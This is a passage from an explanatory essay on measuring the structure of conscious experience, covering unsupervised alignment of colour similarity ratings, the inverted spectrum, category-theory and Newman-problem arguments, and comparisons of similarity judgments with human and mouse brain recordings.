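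The matching rate has to be interpreted together with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. In the example with three chips, the best alignment pairs no chip with itself, so the matching rate is zero even though the structures are identical. If two people had the same set of qualities attached to different stimuli, we would expect a low distance and a low matching rate. If the distance is high, the structures differ, and a low matching rate is not evidence of a swap.

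Beating chance is also easy. An alignment that only matched each red with some red and each blue with some blue would score well above the chance rate of 1.1%. The rate also depends on how many colours there are and how similar they are, so 50% with 93 colours is not comparable with 50% with nine.

### Colours without labels

Kawakita and colleagues randomly drew two non-overlapping groups of 128 people from the 426 participants with typical colour vision and took 75 ratings from each person, giving 9,600 ratings per group, or about 2.2 for each pair of colours. They built a matrix from each group's ratings, aligned the two matrices, and repeated the procedure with 20 random draws. They then did the same with groups of colour-blind participants, most of whom were probably red-green colour blind, and between colour-blind and colour-typical groups.

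| Groups aligned | Correlation in one example | Average matching rate | Right colour among top three | Right colour among top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |

Without being told which colour was which, the computer paired about 47 of the 93 colours correctly between two groups with typical vision. The right colour was almost always among its top five matches. Accuracy was far above chance in all 20 draws, but the draws were not independent, because each used 256 of the same 426 people and any two shared about 150. In the colour-blind sample, every draw used all but one of the participants.

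These alignments could have failed even with correlations around 0.9. In the example with a correlation of 0.88, the matching rate was only 38%, well below the average. Kawakita and colleagues point to simulations in which two matrices correlate at about 0.9 but fail to align. In their own simulations, all with correlations of about 0.7, the matching rate ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance.

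Alignment between the typical and colour-blind groups failed almost completely. In the example with a correlation of 0.66, only one of the 93 colours matched, the number expected from guessing. A researcher using only representational similarity analysis would probably have reported a fairly strong resemblance. If the 200 runs found the best plan, some other assignment of colours preserves the distances better than pairing each colour with itself.

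Kawakita and colleagues think the likely cause of this failure is a local difference between the maps. Greenish and reddish colours lie close together on the colour-blind groups' map but far apart on the typical map. Noise cannot easily explain the failure, because the colour-blind groups aligned with one another slightly better than the typical groups did. It also doesn't look like a swap of qualities, because the Gromov-Wasserstein distance was consistently higher between the two samples than within either of them.

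The two samples used different response scales, and the one for colour-blind participants had no zero in the middle. Shifting or stretching a scale does not by itself change which one-to-one matching is best. But a visible gap in the middle might encourage people to decide first whether two colours are similar or different, and so to bunch their answers on either side. Because both halves of the colour-blind sample would share this habit, it could spoil their alignment with the typical groups without spoiling their alignment with each other. Histogram matching would be an easy way to check. Since the map shows what one would expect of people who have trouble telling red from green, the scale is unlikely to be the main cause.

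The failure's implications for any particular colour are less clear. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that red is relationally equivalent among people with typical colour vision, but not between them and colour-blind people. Their result seems to apply to blue as well, even though red-green colour blindness mainly affects other colours. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, argues that a single difference changes the relations throughout a structure, so two people who see red differently also see every other colour differently. In the matrix of 93 colours, moving one colour alters 92 of the 4,278 distances (about 2%), one for each of the other colours. The matching rate does not settle the philosophical question of whether such a small change to blue's relations amounts to a different experience of blue.

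Kawakita and colleagues treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, partly because they have also aligned human colour judgments with those of large language models, which they do not claim are conscious.

### From groups to individuals

All of these results concern groups. In a press release about the study by Kawakita and colleagues, Oizumi said that without aligning individuals "we could not say anything about individual differences".

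Kawakita and colleagues tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, and only the groups of 128 gave matching rates clearly above chance in every random draw. To align individuals instead of groups, each participant therefore has to supply as much data as would normally come from dozens of people.

Individuals probably differ in how they judge colour similarity. In an experiment with 58 colours, researchers asked people to compare three colours at a time and built a separate map from each participant's judgments. A person's own map predicted their remaining judgments better than other people's maps or a standard colour space did. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one in which colours shaded into each other more continuously.

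Researchers could also use unsupervised alignment to sort people into types by the structure of their colour experience, without relying on a screening test for colour blindness. They would align every pair of people's structures (1,225 pairs for 50 people), measure how far apart each pair is, and group people whose structures are close. Some types might match known forms of colour blindness, and others might divide the group now considered typical.

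Such a table would need a baseline, which researchers could get by having each participant rate every pair twice, on separate days, and aligning the person's first matrix with the second. If alignment matched 60% of colours correctly within a person and 58% between people, there would be little reason to think that people's similarity structures differ. If it matched 90% within a person and 58% between people, the gap would be hard to explain by careless answers.

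Two people whose colour similarity structures do not align would provide a particularly good test of IIT. The theory implies that their Φ-folds for colour should also differ, in a way that accounts for the difference in their judgments.

### How an alignment can mislead

The most serious difficulty is near-symmetry. Suppose three colours lie on a line, with distances of 1.4 between the first two, 1.6 between the last two, and 3 between the ends. A second person has exactly the same structure, but small rating errors swap the 1.4 and the 1.6. The two lines now fit exactly when one is reversed, which matches only the middle colour to itself. The matching rate is therefore 33%, although the two sets of distances correlate at 0.97 when each colour is paired with itself. Someone who looked only at the matching rate could conclude that the two people see the end colours the other way round.

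A circle of evenly spaced hues can't be aligned uniquely, because rotating it by any number of places or flipping it over leaves every distance unchanged. Nine such hues have 18 perfect matchings, and only one pairs every hue with itself. Finding that one would be a matter of luck, so failing to find it would not be evidence about experience. Real colours are less symmetrical, and including differences in lightness and saturation, as the 93-colour set does, helps to tell the hues apart. Kawakita and colleagues argue that the more relations researchers measure, the more uniquely they can characterise an experience. They suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as how similar a musical tone is to a colour. Reporting the best few matchings would also help, since readers could then see whether a very different one fits almost as well.

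A good result is also less impressive when there are too few items. With three colours, a random matching has a one in six chance of being completely correct. With nine, the chance is one in 362,880, so luck is no longer a serious worry, but a structure of nine points is more likely to have an accidental symmetry than one of 93.

Noise usually lowers the matching rate, which is misleading when one group's answers are noisier than the other's. The noise that Bosten and Franklin suspect in younger children's ratings would also make three-year-olds align less well with adults than twelve-year-olds do, even if all of them saw colours alike. Researchers can check for this by first aligning two random halves of each age group with each other. If the two halves of the three-year-old group don't align, the group's failure to align with adults is not evidence that three-year-olds see colours differently.

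Averaging can produce the opposite error, in which two groups align even though the people in them differ. If half the population has one colour structure and half has another, random assignment will almost certainly give two groups of 128 a similar mix, with about 64 people of each type in each group. The two averages will be nearly identical and will align well, even though a person of one type might not align with a person of the other.

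The colour-blind sample is close to a real case. As Kawakita and colleagues note, its members varied in how severe their red-green deficiency was, yet random groups of them aligned slightly better than groups with typical vision. The 51% matching rate among people with typical vision is therefore good evidence that the average structure is stable and distinctive enough to align without labels, but much weaker evidence that any two of the 426 participants would align.

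## What follows when two people's similarity structures match

If researchers align two people's colour matrices and each colour matches the same colour in the other matrix with almost no error, they still need a further assumption to conclude that red looks the same to both people. They must assume that experiences with the same similarities to one another are the same experiences. The reverse assumption, that people with the same experiences will find the same similarities among them, is much safer. In music, two performances of a tune in the same key have the same intervals between their notes, but so does a performance in another key, where the notes are different.

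In their *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, Kawakita and colleagues write that they assume identical qualia have identical similarity relations, but do not claim the reverse. They therefore treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They were replying to Moharramipour and Lau, who, judging by the reply, objected that the study took matching similarity structures as a sign of identical experiences. Kawakita and colleagues call this a misconception, though they also say that their revision moderated some "philosophical overreach". The workshop version of the study does invite the objection. In it, they wrote that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's, though they added "from a structural perspective". The 2025 article instead uses "relationally equivalent", which is as much as an alignment can support.

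If identical experiences always have identical similarities, people whose similarities differ must have different experiences. This applies to the similarities people experience, which their ratings only approximate. Two people with identical colour experiences could give different ratings if one paid more attention to lightness and the other to hue. A difference in similarities also implies only that some of the experiences differ, not which ones. The colour-blind groups' failure to align shows that even blue looks different to them only if we also assume that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the experience it is.

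### The inverted spectrum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a case John Locke imagined in 1689, in which a violet gives one person the experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both people would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

An example with eight hues, equally spaced around a circle, shows when similarity ratings would miss such a case. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them the shorter way round, so neighbours are 1 apart and opposites, such as red and green, are 4 apart. In this example, a second person has the same eight qualities but gets them from different chips. The table shows two ways this could happen without changing any distance.

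| Chip | Second person's experience after a half-turn | Second person's experience after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Red | green | green |
| Orange | turquoise | lime |
| Yellow | blue | yellow |
| Lime | purple | orange |
| Green | red | red |
| Turquoise | orange | purple |
| Blue | yellow | blue |
| Purple | lime | turquoise |

After the half-turn, the red and orange chips look green and turquoise to the second person. Green and turquoise are also neighbours, so they rate the pair as everyone else does.

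There are 16 such relabellings. Red can go to any of the eight places and orange to either place next to red, which fixes the places of the other six hues (8 × 2 = 16). One of the 16 leaves every hue where it was, but the distances alone give no reason to prefer it to the other 15.

Red, yellow, green and blue each have a pure shade, one that doesn't look like a mixture of other hues, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. If the circle turned by one place, so that the red chip looked orange to the second person, they would report that no red chip looked pure. Requiring pure hues to go to pure hues therefore halves the number of relabellings, leaving 8. One of these is the half-turn, which exchanges yellow and blue as in Locke's story.

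Measured colour space is also asymmetric, since people can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. If the gaps on either side of purple grow from 1 to 1.5 to represent this, only 2 of the original 16 relabellings still preserve every distance. One changes nothing, and the other keeps purple and lime in place but swaps red with blue, orange with turquoise, and yellow with green. If the yellow chip is also lighter than the rest, adding, say, 0.2 to each of its distances, the second relabelling no longer preserves every distance, because yellow is now 1.2 from orange while green is still 1 from turquoise.

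Real colours have both kinds of unevenness. Yellows are most vivid when light, and reds and blues when darker. Someone with a half-turn inversion would therefore judge the most vivid colours they called blue to be lighter than the most vivid ones they called yellow. They would also fail to distinguish some bluish reds that other people can tell apart. Locke was wrong to think nobody could detect the inversion, at least if the person's colour judgments were otherwise normal.

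The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem with yellow. One exchanges red and green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third combines the two. Other irregularities count against them. The extra steps between blue and red would make a red-green exchange detectable. Darkening also turns yellow into what looks like a different colour, brown, while dark blue still looks blue.

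The alignments between groups with typical vision suggest that the lopsidedness is large enough to show up in ratings. If an inverted matching had fitted almost as well as the ordinary one, chance differences between the groups would probably have produced it in some of the 20 random draws. But the matching rate stayed well above chance in every draw.

Some philosophers reply that the question doesn't depend on human colour vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggested considering someone who sees only black, white and greys, for whom reversing the scale seems to preserve every distance between shades. Ned Block argued that it would be enough if creatures could have a more symmetrical colour space than ours. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answered that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. This dispute matters little for experiments on people, but IIT is meant to apply to any conscious system,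 so its proponents can't dismiss a possible creature just because it isn't human.

### What the lopsidedness leaves open

In all these cases, two people have the same set of qualities but attach them to different stimuli. A lopsided similarity structure rules out such exchanges, but the second person might have a different set of qualities arranged in the same pattern. Similarly, swapping the notes of an irregular tune among themselves would change some of its intervals, but playing it in another key would preserve them all.

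Allen objects that two people could see every colour differently even though their experiences had the same structure. He also raises the possibility of a being that sorts and compares colours as we do but experiences nothing. Similarity ratings could not rule out either case, because by assumption the ratings would be identical.

There is also a biological reason to doubt that such differences are common among people. Two people with typical vision have similar eyes and similarly organised brains, so it would be surprising if they experienced wholly different qualities in the same arrangement. This reason weakens when the two systems are less alike.

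Allen says the researchers believe that experiences with the same overall structure are identical, but Kawakita and colleagues deny this. Allen's objection does apply to a more ambitious idea that Tsuchiya, one of those colleagues, has developed elsewhere.

### The argument from the Yoneda lemma

In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) hope to eventually justify defining experiences by their relations. They rely on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. In a category, every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. Two objects are isomorphic, or the same for the purposes of that category, if some arrow from one to the other has an arrow back that exactly undoes it.

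The Yoneda lemma implies that A and B are isomorphic if and only if A's arrows to all the objects in the category correspond systematically to B's. In symbols,

hᴬ ≅ hᴮ if and only if A ≅ B,

where hᴬ stands for all the arrows from A. An object's relations therefore fix it up to isomorphism. To get from here to the view that matching similarities mean matching qualia, one needs an argument like this:

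1. Qualia and the relations between them form a category.
2. In any category, an object's relations to all the objects fix it up to isomorphism.
3. Isomorphic qualia feel the same.
4. Similarity judgments supply the relations.
5. So if two qualia have the same similarities to all qualia, they feel the same.

Mathematicians have proved the lemma, so any weakness in the argument must lie in how it applies the lemma to qualia. Tsuchiya and Saigo present their own categories as toy examples. One contains the colours of a red sunset, a red crayon and a red wine, with an arrow between any two that are nearly indistinguishable. Arrows in a category must combine, so if the sunset is nearly indistinguishable from the crayon, and the crayon from the wine, the sunset must be nearly indistinguishable from the wine. This does not hold in general, although Tsuchiya and Saigo say it clearly does. In a long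 row of chips from red to yellow, each chip can be nearly indistinguishable from the next, but combining all the arrows would make red nearly indistinguishable from yellow.

They acknowledge the worry and suggest enriched categories, which allow degrees of similarity. In the version that fits dissimilarity ratings best, each pair of objects gets a number instead of an arrow, and the rule for combining arrows becomes a requirement that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The number from A to B need not equal the number from B to A, so this version can accommodate ratings that change with the order of presentation. It can't accommodate ratings that break the detour rule, and researchers would have to check the raw ratings for reliable violations.

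Isomorphic qualia feel the same only if the arrows capture fine enough differences between experiences. In the toy category, isomorphic only means nearly indistinguishable in colour, so the sunset and the wine could still look slightly different. The argument also needs relations to every quale, including tones, tastes and pains, but the largest colour study asked one question about 93 colours. Tsuchiya and Saigo themselves note that very few experiments have measured more than one kind of relation between the same items.

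More data would help with these problems, but not with comparing two people. The lemma is about two objects in the same category, and its conclusion depends on comparing them directly. In the simplest case, there is at most one arrow from any object to any other. Suppose A and B have arrows to exactly the same objects. A has an arrow to itself, so B must have an arrow to A. By the same reasoning, A has an arrow to B, so the two are isomorphic. The version with distances also relies on a direct comparison. A is 0 from itself, so if B has the same distances as A to everything, including A, then B is 0 from A.

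That comparison is possible within one person, and Tsuchiya and Saigo's main proposed application is to compare a person's red in central vision with the same person's red in the periphery. But nobody can directly compare one person's red with another's. The lemma would apply to a single category containing everyone's qualia, but only by using a comparison that no experiment can make. If each person instead has a separate category, researchers can establish at most that two people's categories have the same structure, which could be true even if the two people's qualities were entirely different.

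Tsuchiya and Saigo also try out a prediction on a well-known illusion, in which two squares on a drawn checkerboard are the same grey but one looks much darker because of a painted shadow. If relations to the surroundings determine how the squares look, removing the differences in those relations should make the squares look the same. After they painted four of the other squares white, Saigo saw the two greys as the same, while Tsuchiya found them much more alike but still distinguishable. This illustrates how strongly context affects appearance, which vision scientists already knew, but it gives little support to the claim that relations make a quale what it is, since surroundings could change how a square looks even if its look were an intrinsic quality.

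Tsuchiya and Saigo also answer a critic who imagines an unfamiliar creature called Karl. From Karl's behaviour we learn that one of his experiences is more like a second than a third, but we can't tell whether they are shades of red, shades of green or smells. They reply that a large enough collection of relations would tell us. To support their view that colours depend on one another, they point out that brain damage can remove all colour from part of the visual field, but no clinical report describes a patient who lost only red. We would also expect this if the brain processed all hues with the same cells, regardless of what makes red the quality it is. More relations would rule out many guesses about Karl. But if he had colours arranged exactly like ours with different qualities, his relations would match ours however many we collected.

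### Newman's problem

Max Newman raised his objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. If we number eight coins and call two of them neighbours when their numbers are consecutive, with 8 next to 1, the coins have the same pattern of neighbours as the eight hues. We can do this with any eight things, because we can define a relation just by listing the pairs it holds between. If all we know about eight experiences is that some relation among them has this pattern, we know only that there are eight of them.

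Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that Newman's objection also threatens theories of consciousness. Similarity ratings are less vulnerable to it than a purely abstract structure, because researchers can specify the relation they mean by asking how alike two colours look, a question participants understand. But a theory that covers animals and other systems can't depend on shared language to give its structures meaning. IIT provides a procedure for calculating a system's Φ-structure, but Kleiner objects that it doesn't supply an interpretation of that structure in terms of experience. If "this experience has structure E" means only that someone could arrange its elements in the pattern E, the claim is true of any experience with the right number of elements.

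Kleiner thinks a better definition solves the problem. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, had already shown that the usual definition is too permissive. If one set of distances counts as a structure of experience, so do the same distances multiplied by any positive number. Kleiner and Ludwig also require that something in the experience itself correspond to the relation, so that it persists through every change that preserves the relation and disappears with every change that breaks it. Suppose someone sees two similar reds and is aware of their similarity. The experienced similarity remains if both change to similar greens, but disappears if one changes to blue. A relation that someone has merely defined by numbering the qualities has nothing in experience that behaves this way.

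The definition tests a relation by looking at changes that preserve it, so it fails for a single relation so lopsided that every change alters it. Kleiner responds that such a relation is not a structure of experience at all. That would be awkward for colour similarity, because its lopsidedness is what excludes most inverted spectra. However, Kleiner allows several relations that each have some symmetry, even if the whole collection has none. One could treat colour similarity this way, with a separate relation for each degree of difference.

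The definition gives structural claims some content, but it doesn't make matching structures sufficient for matching experiences, because two people could be aware of the same pattern of similarities among different qualities. The philosopher Lyre's *Neurophenomenal Structuralism* (2022) takes the bolder position that experiences are entirely relational. According to Kleiner, Lyre answers Newman by arguing that the sense organs preserve some relations in space and time in the brain, so we can refer to those relations directly. Kleiner points out that this concerns how a person's brain represents the world, not what a theory's claims about experience mean.

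Hendren and colleagues reply to Newman with IIT's claim that a colour's similarities to other colours follow from its own internal structure. On this view, red and orange could not have been less alike than they are, given what each is like in itself, so the pattern of similarities is not an arbitrary arrangement of featureless points.

A critic can answer that this moves Newman's problem inside the quale, because the internal structure of red is itself made of distinctions and relations. IIT's proponents can respond that a relation in IIT is a particular kind of causal overlap among units that someone could in principle manipulate, and that numbering eight coins doesn't give them causal powers. This makes the physical side of the identity more than an abstract pattern, but the same has to be shown for the experiential side. Introspection can help with space, where people can point to the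 parts that the theory's relations are supposed to match, but not with redness. For colour, IIT's reply therefore depends on an internal structure that its proponents have yet to describe.

IIT also conflicts with the view that similarities alone determine what an experience is like. Two people could have different Φ-folds for every colour and still have the same distances between those Φ-folds. IIT would then imply that red looks different to each of them, even though their similarity judgments matched perfectly.

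## Comparing similarity judgments with patterns of brain activity

Different Φ-folds can produce the same similarity judgments, so a test of IIT has to examine the brain itself. Nobody can yet work out the Φ-structure of a piece of human cortex. But researchers can record how the brain responds to each colour or moving pattern, and put the differences between those responses in a dissimilarity matrix of the same form as the one they build from ratings.

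### From recordings to a matrix

Researchers represent the brain's response to each stimulus as a list of numbers. If they record single neurons, each number is one neuron's response. In functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, each number is the response of a voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. In magnetoencephalography (MEG), each number is the magnetic signal at one sensor outside the head.

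Suppose three neurons fire 8, 4 and 0 times a second for red; 6, 5 and 1 times for orange; and 1, 2 and 9 times for blue. The simplest way to compare two colours is to square the difference for each neuron, add up the squares and take the square root. Red and orange are √(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 apart, orange and blue are 9.9 apart, and red and blue are 11.6 apart. These three distances fill the neural matrix, and they match people's judgment that red is more like orange than like blue.

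Other measures can give a different order. Suppose a paler red makes the same neurons fire at half the rate, 4, 2 and 0. By the first measure, it is 4.5 from red, further than orange. Many researchers instead use 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of firing rates, which ignores how strong the response is overall. That measure puts the paler red at a distance of 0 from red and orange at 0.06. Researchers could also train a classifier to tell two stimuli apart from the recordings and use its accuracy as the distance. An experimenter who tries all three and reports only the one that best fits the ratings makes the test easier to pass.

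The two matrices also have different units. This doesn't matter when researchers correlate them, because doubling every distance in one matrix doesn't change the correlation. But GWOT subtracts the distances in one matrix from those in the other, so researchers have to put both on a common scale first.

Ideally, both matrices come from the same people. Hirao, Miyamae and colleagues (2025) published *A neuroimaging dataset during sequential color qualia similarity judgments*, which contains functional MRI data from 35 people who compared two of nine colours on each trial. On half the trials they did not report a judgment. Activity on an ordinary trial mixes seeing the colours with choosing an answer and pressing a button, so a neural matrix could match the ratings just because it contains traces of the answers. Outside the scanner, the researchers also tested how well each person could tell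 colours apart, so one could ask whether the brain data fit people's similarity judgments better than they fit the discrimination data that Rosenthal prefers.

### A structural requirement for neural correlates

The neural correlate of an experience is usually taken to be the minimum neural activity sufficient for it. Much of the activity that accompanies seeing red does not qualify, because it comes before the experience, follows from it or shares a cause with it. In 2021 the philosophers Fink, Kob and Lyre argued that the neural basis of a family of experiences must preserve the similarities among those experiences, a requirement that would exclude some of this activity.

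Every similarity among the experiences needs a counterpart in the brain, but the brain can have further structure that makes no difference to experience. Several neural states can go with the same colour. Otherwise, the death of a few neurons would have to change how red looks. Because the neural states must match the similarities among colours, nobody can find the neural correlate of red by studying red alone. Researchers would have to map a person's whole colour space and look for a neural system whose states have the same arrangement.

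Fink, Kob and Lyre use a 2009 functional MRI study by Brouwer and Heeger as their example. The stimuli were eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space. For each visual area, Brouwer and Heeger reduced the voxel patterns to two dimensions and plotted them. The colours formed a closed loop in the same order as the ring in V4, but not in V1, an earlier area where visual signals first reach the cortex. In a region that specialises in motion, the colours were scattered at random. Fink, Kob and Lyre concluded that V4 is the best current candidate for the neural correlate of colour experience, and that V1 probably isn't a neural correlate of it, although it processes colour.

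Brouwer and Heeger's study had only five participants, and it compared their brain activity with a standard colour space, not with their own similarity judgments. In *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices*, a classifier used optical images of a monkey's cortex to identify which of eight hues the monkey was viewing. It beat the chance rate of 12.5% in both V1 and V4, and was more accurate in V4. V1 therefore has information about hue, although Brouwer and Heeger did not find the hues arranged there as they are in the colour space. V1 might have that arrangement at a finer scale, since each voxel averages over many neurons. Fink, Kob and Lyre accept that better measurements could overturn the exclusion of a brain area, and that several areas might meet the requirement equally well.

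The arrangement can also change within a fraction of a second, which functional MRI is too slow to detect. Goddard and Mullen, in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography* (2025), recorded eight people viewing 14 hues at three levels of luminance, each for more than 3,800 trials. They compared the neural similarities with three models, based on the signals in the eye's cones, perceptual differences between hues, and each participant's own colour names. All three correlated with the recordings, so a correlation with one was not evidence against the others. They therefore looked at what each model explained that the other two did not. Soon after a colour appeared, similar hues clustered into broad groups, and later the differences within each group emerged. The sequence was the same whether participants were matching exact colours or colour categories.

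If people's ratings fit the later pattern better than the earlier one, that might help show when the experience occurs, or it might only mean that people base their ratings on the later activity. In either case, a researcher who says that a brain area has the same structure as colour experience has to specify when the area has that structure.

### Moving stripes in people and mice

In *Common Phenomenal and Neural Substrate Geometry in Visual Motion Perception*, Robinson and colleagues (2025) compared similarity judgments from people with the activity of single neurons in mice, because researchers can rarely record single neurons in healthy people.

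The human part of the study had 171 participants and 48 moving stimuli, which combined eight directions with six spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is how finely spaced a pattern is, such as how many stripes fit in a given width. Participants rated how different their experiences of motion were for pairs of stimuli. According to Robinson and colleagues, the resulting structure was not what one would expect from the stimuli's physical parameters, alone or in combination.

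For the neural part, they used optical imaging to record 751 neurons in the primary visual cortex of nine mice, about 83 per mouse, while the animals saw a similar set of stimuli. They recorded the mice awake and under a light dose of the anaesthetic isoflurane (0.6–0.8%), which makes the animals unresponsive although their neurons still respond to stimuli. They calculated a distance matrix from the population responses to compare with the human one.

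The two structures had features in common, both when the mice were awake and when they were anaesthetised. An organisation with directions as categories best explained both structures.

This is a real link between reported experience and single neurons, but the shared feature is fairly simple. In the simplest categorical model, two stimuli are close if they move in the same direction and far apart otherwise. Swapping upward and leftward motion throughout would leave the model's similarity matrix unchanged, as would any other shuffling of the eight directions. If neighbouring directions are also closer than opposite ones, most of these shuffles change the matrix, but the eight directions can still be rotated or flipped in 16 ways without changing it. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) finds exact symmetries of this kind in sets of nine saturated hues and twelve directions of motion.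 Adding spatial frequencies does not break such symmetries if every direction is paired with the same six.

Irregularities could distinguish the directions, as the unevenness of colour space does for hues, but mice and people may not have the same ones. People see fine detail better when lines are horizontal or vertical than when they are oblique. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* reports the reverse for vertical lines in mouse V1, where they were harder to tell apart using the neural responses than oblique ones. The geometry also shifted with the orientations a mouse had recently seen. Mice are therefore least suitable as substitutes for people in studying these irregularities, which are the parts of the human structure that would make a match most convincing.

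Recording only primary visual cortex also limits the result. Applying Fink, Kob and Lyre's requirement means comparing brain areas, and a match in primary visual cortex does not show that this area fits the judgments better than the next one would.

The present design does not measure the mice's own similarity structure. Animals can't give ratings, but researchers can infer similarity from behaviour. Matteucci, Zattera and colleagues (2021), in *Rats spontaneously perceive global motion direction of drifting plaids*, trained rats to report which way a pattern was drifting, then briefly showed a different pattern just before the target. The more the brief pattern biased the rats' answers, the more similar the two patterns must have looked to them. For sounds, *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* compares perceptual maps inferred from the behaviour of both species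 and finds them very similar, even though people chose between two responses and mice either responded or held back. With a map like this for motion, researchers could compare a mouse's neurons with the same mouse's judgments, and separately test whether mice and people judge motion alike. The present design combines these two comparisons, so if the human ratings had not matched the mouse neurons, researchers could not have told which comparison had failed.

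### What the anaesthetised mice could mean

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the lightly anaesthetised mice may have been conscious of the motion although they could not respond to it. This is possible, because people can be conscious while unresponsive, as they are when they dream.

The other possibility is that this geometry does not depend on consciousness. Neurons in primary visual cortex might sort stimuli by direction whenever signals arrive from the eye, whether or not the subject consciously sees them. Two findings give this some support.

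*Anesthesia Lowers Spatial Frequency Preference in the Primary Visual Cortex* compares the same mouse neurons before and during isoflurane anaesthesia. Under the drug, the neurons preferred coarser patterns (lower spatial frequencies), but their orientation preferences stayed intact. Because stripes drift at right angles to their orientation, neurons that keep their orientation preferences still distinguish all pairs of directions except opposite ones. A match between similarity judgments and brain activity that rests mainly on direction would therefore probably survive isoflurane even if the animal's experience did not. The similarity structure across spatial frequencies should be more sensitive to the drug, and would make a better comparison between the two states.

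The other finding comes from a mouse version of blindsight, the condition in which people respond to things they say they can't see. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* reports evidence that primary visual cortex and the hippocampus work in series to produce conscious vision in an intact brain. If so, the geometry in primary visual cortex could be intact even when a later stage needed for conscious vision had stopped working. The word "putatively" in the title is appropriate because the researchers used behaviour to infer when a mouse was conscious.

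The existing data can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because both predict the same matrices. Recordings under deeper anaesthesia would help. If the organisation by direction persisted at doses where almost everyone agrees that experience is gone, its presence under light anaesthesia would be no evidence of consciousness. If it faded at about the dose where people lose consciousness, the case for conscious mice would be stronger. However, deep anaesthesia also weakens neural responses in general, which could be enough to destroy the organisation.

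If the geometry persists without consciousness, Fink, Kob and Lyre's requirement still holds, because they present preserving similarities as necessary for a neural correlate, not sufficient. But a match between judgments and recordings would then show what an experience is like only in a system already known to be having one.

### The symmetry account

Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, offer a reason to expect different brains to share part of their geometry. They assume that the structure of experience mirrors the geometry of neural activity, and propose that symmetry shapes this geometry. A symmetry here is a set of transformations that leave something important unchanged.

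A cat is still a cat when it moves to the right. Its image shifts, and in the early visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, the pattern of activity shifts as well. An encoding is equivariant if shifting the image and then encoding it gives the same activity as encoding the original image and then making the corresponding change to the activity:

f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x)

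Here x is the image, g is the shift, f maps images to brain activity, and ρ(g) is the change in activity that corresponds to the shift.

Suppose six neurons in a row respond to position. A cat in one place makes them fire at 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and a cat one step to the right makes them fire at 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. A seventh neuron responds to the kind of animal but not to its position. The patterns that a cat produces across all possible positions form one orbit, and the patterns that a dog produces form another. If we ignore position by treating each orbit as a single point, we get the quotient space, in which "cat" is one point and "dog" is another. Oizumi and his co-authors call the cat's location an attribute of the experience and its identity a signature.

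Two hypothetical people have position neurons that work in the same way. In the first person, the seventh neuron fires at 1 for a cat and 3 for a dog. In the second, who has perhaps spent more time with animals, it fires at 1 for a cat and 8 for a dog.

| Neural distance between | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| The cat and the same cat one step away | 2 | 2 |
| The cat and the same cat two steps away | 3.2 | 3.2 |
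| A cat and a dog in the same place | 2 | 7 |

The account's main prediction is that attributes should have the same structure in everyone whose brain has the same equivariance, while the relations among signatures can vary with what each person has learned. Oizumi and colleagues suggest checking attributes with methods that detect overall shape, and signatures separately with methods that compare distances.

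"The same structure" means something weaker here than in the table, because the basic result guarantees only that one orbit can be smoothly stretched into the other. Distances match, up to a uniform distortion, only under stricter conditions. This account treats hue as an attribute, so it firmly predicts that hues form a closed loop for everyone with comparable eyes, but not that everyone spaces them alike. That fits the finding by Emery and colleagues that people differ locally in how they judge hues, but it would also fit many other findings.

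In this account, saturation and lightness are the signatures of colour, which is odd, since we don't seem to learn the difference between a light and a dark grey the way we learn to tell cats from dogs. The account's claims about signatures are also hard to refute. Learning histories can explain why people's signatures disagree, and if they agree, Oizumi and colleagues can point to a shared language, or to the many symmetries a brain has to handle, which they think leave little room for signatures to vary. The prediction about attributes is riskier and would be a good one to test first.

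The paper acknowledges that real brains are at best approximately equivariant, and proposes measuring how far they fall short. It also states that equivariance is not a criterion of consciousness, since a system can have the right symmetries without being conscious, and consciousness may not require them. Convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition software, are equivariant to shifts in an image because engineers build them that way, which on this account is no reason to think they see anything. Finding the same orbits in awake and anaesthetised mice would also not settle whether the anaesthetised mice were conscious.

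Oizumi and his co-authors contrast their symmetry account of why space feels extended with IIT's explanation. They attribute the feeling to the brain having learned to handle shifts and rotations in what it sees, while IIT attributes it to neurons in a grid-like network affecting one another. The two accounts differ on a sheet of neurons that respond to position in an orderly way but have no connections among themselves. The sheet would have the orbits that the symmetry account associates with location but lack the causal structure that IIT identifies with the experience of space.

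### Why activity geometry is not a Φ-structure

Hendren and colleagues recognise that nobody can yet derive Φ-structures from neural data. As a stopgap, they suggest using a structure obtained from neural recordings, which the qualia structure programme calls an information structure. A simple example is a matrix of distances between activity patterns, which differs from a Φ-structure in several ways.

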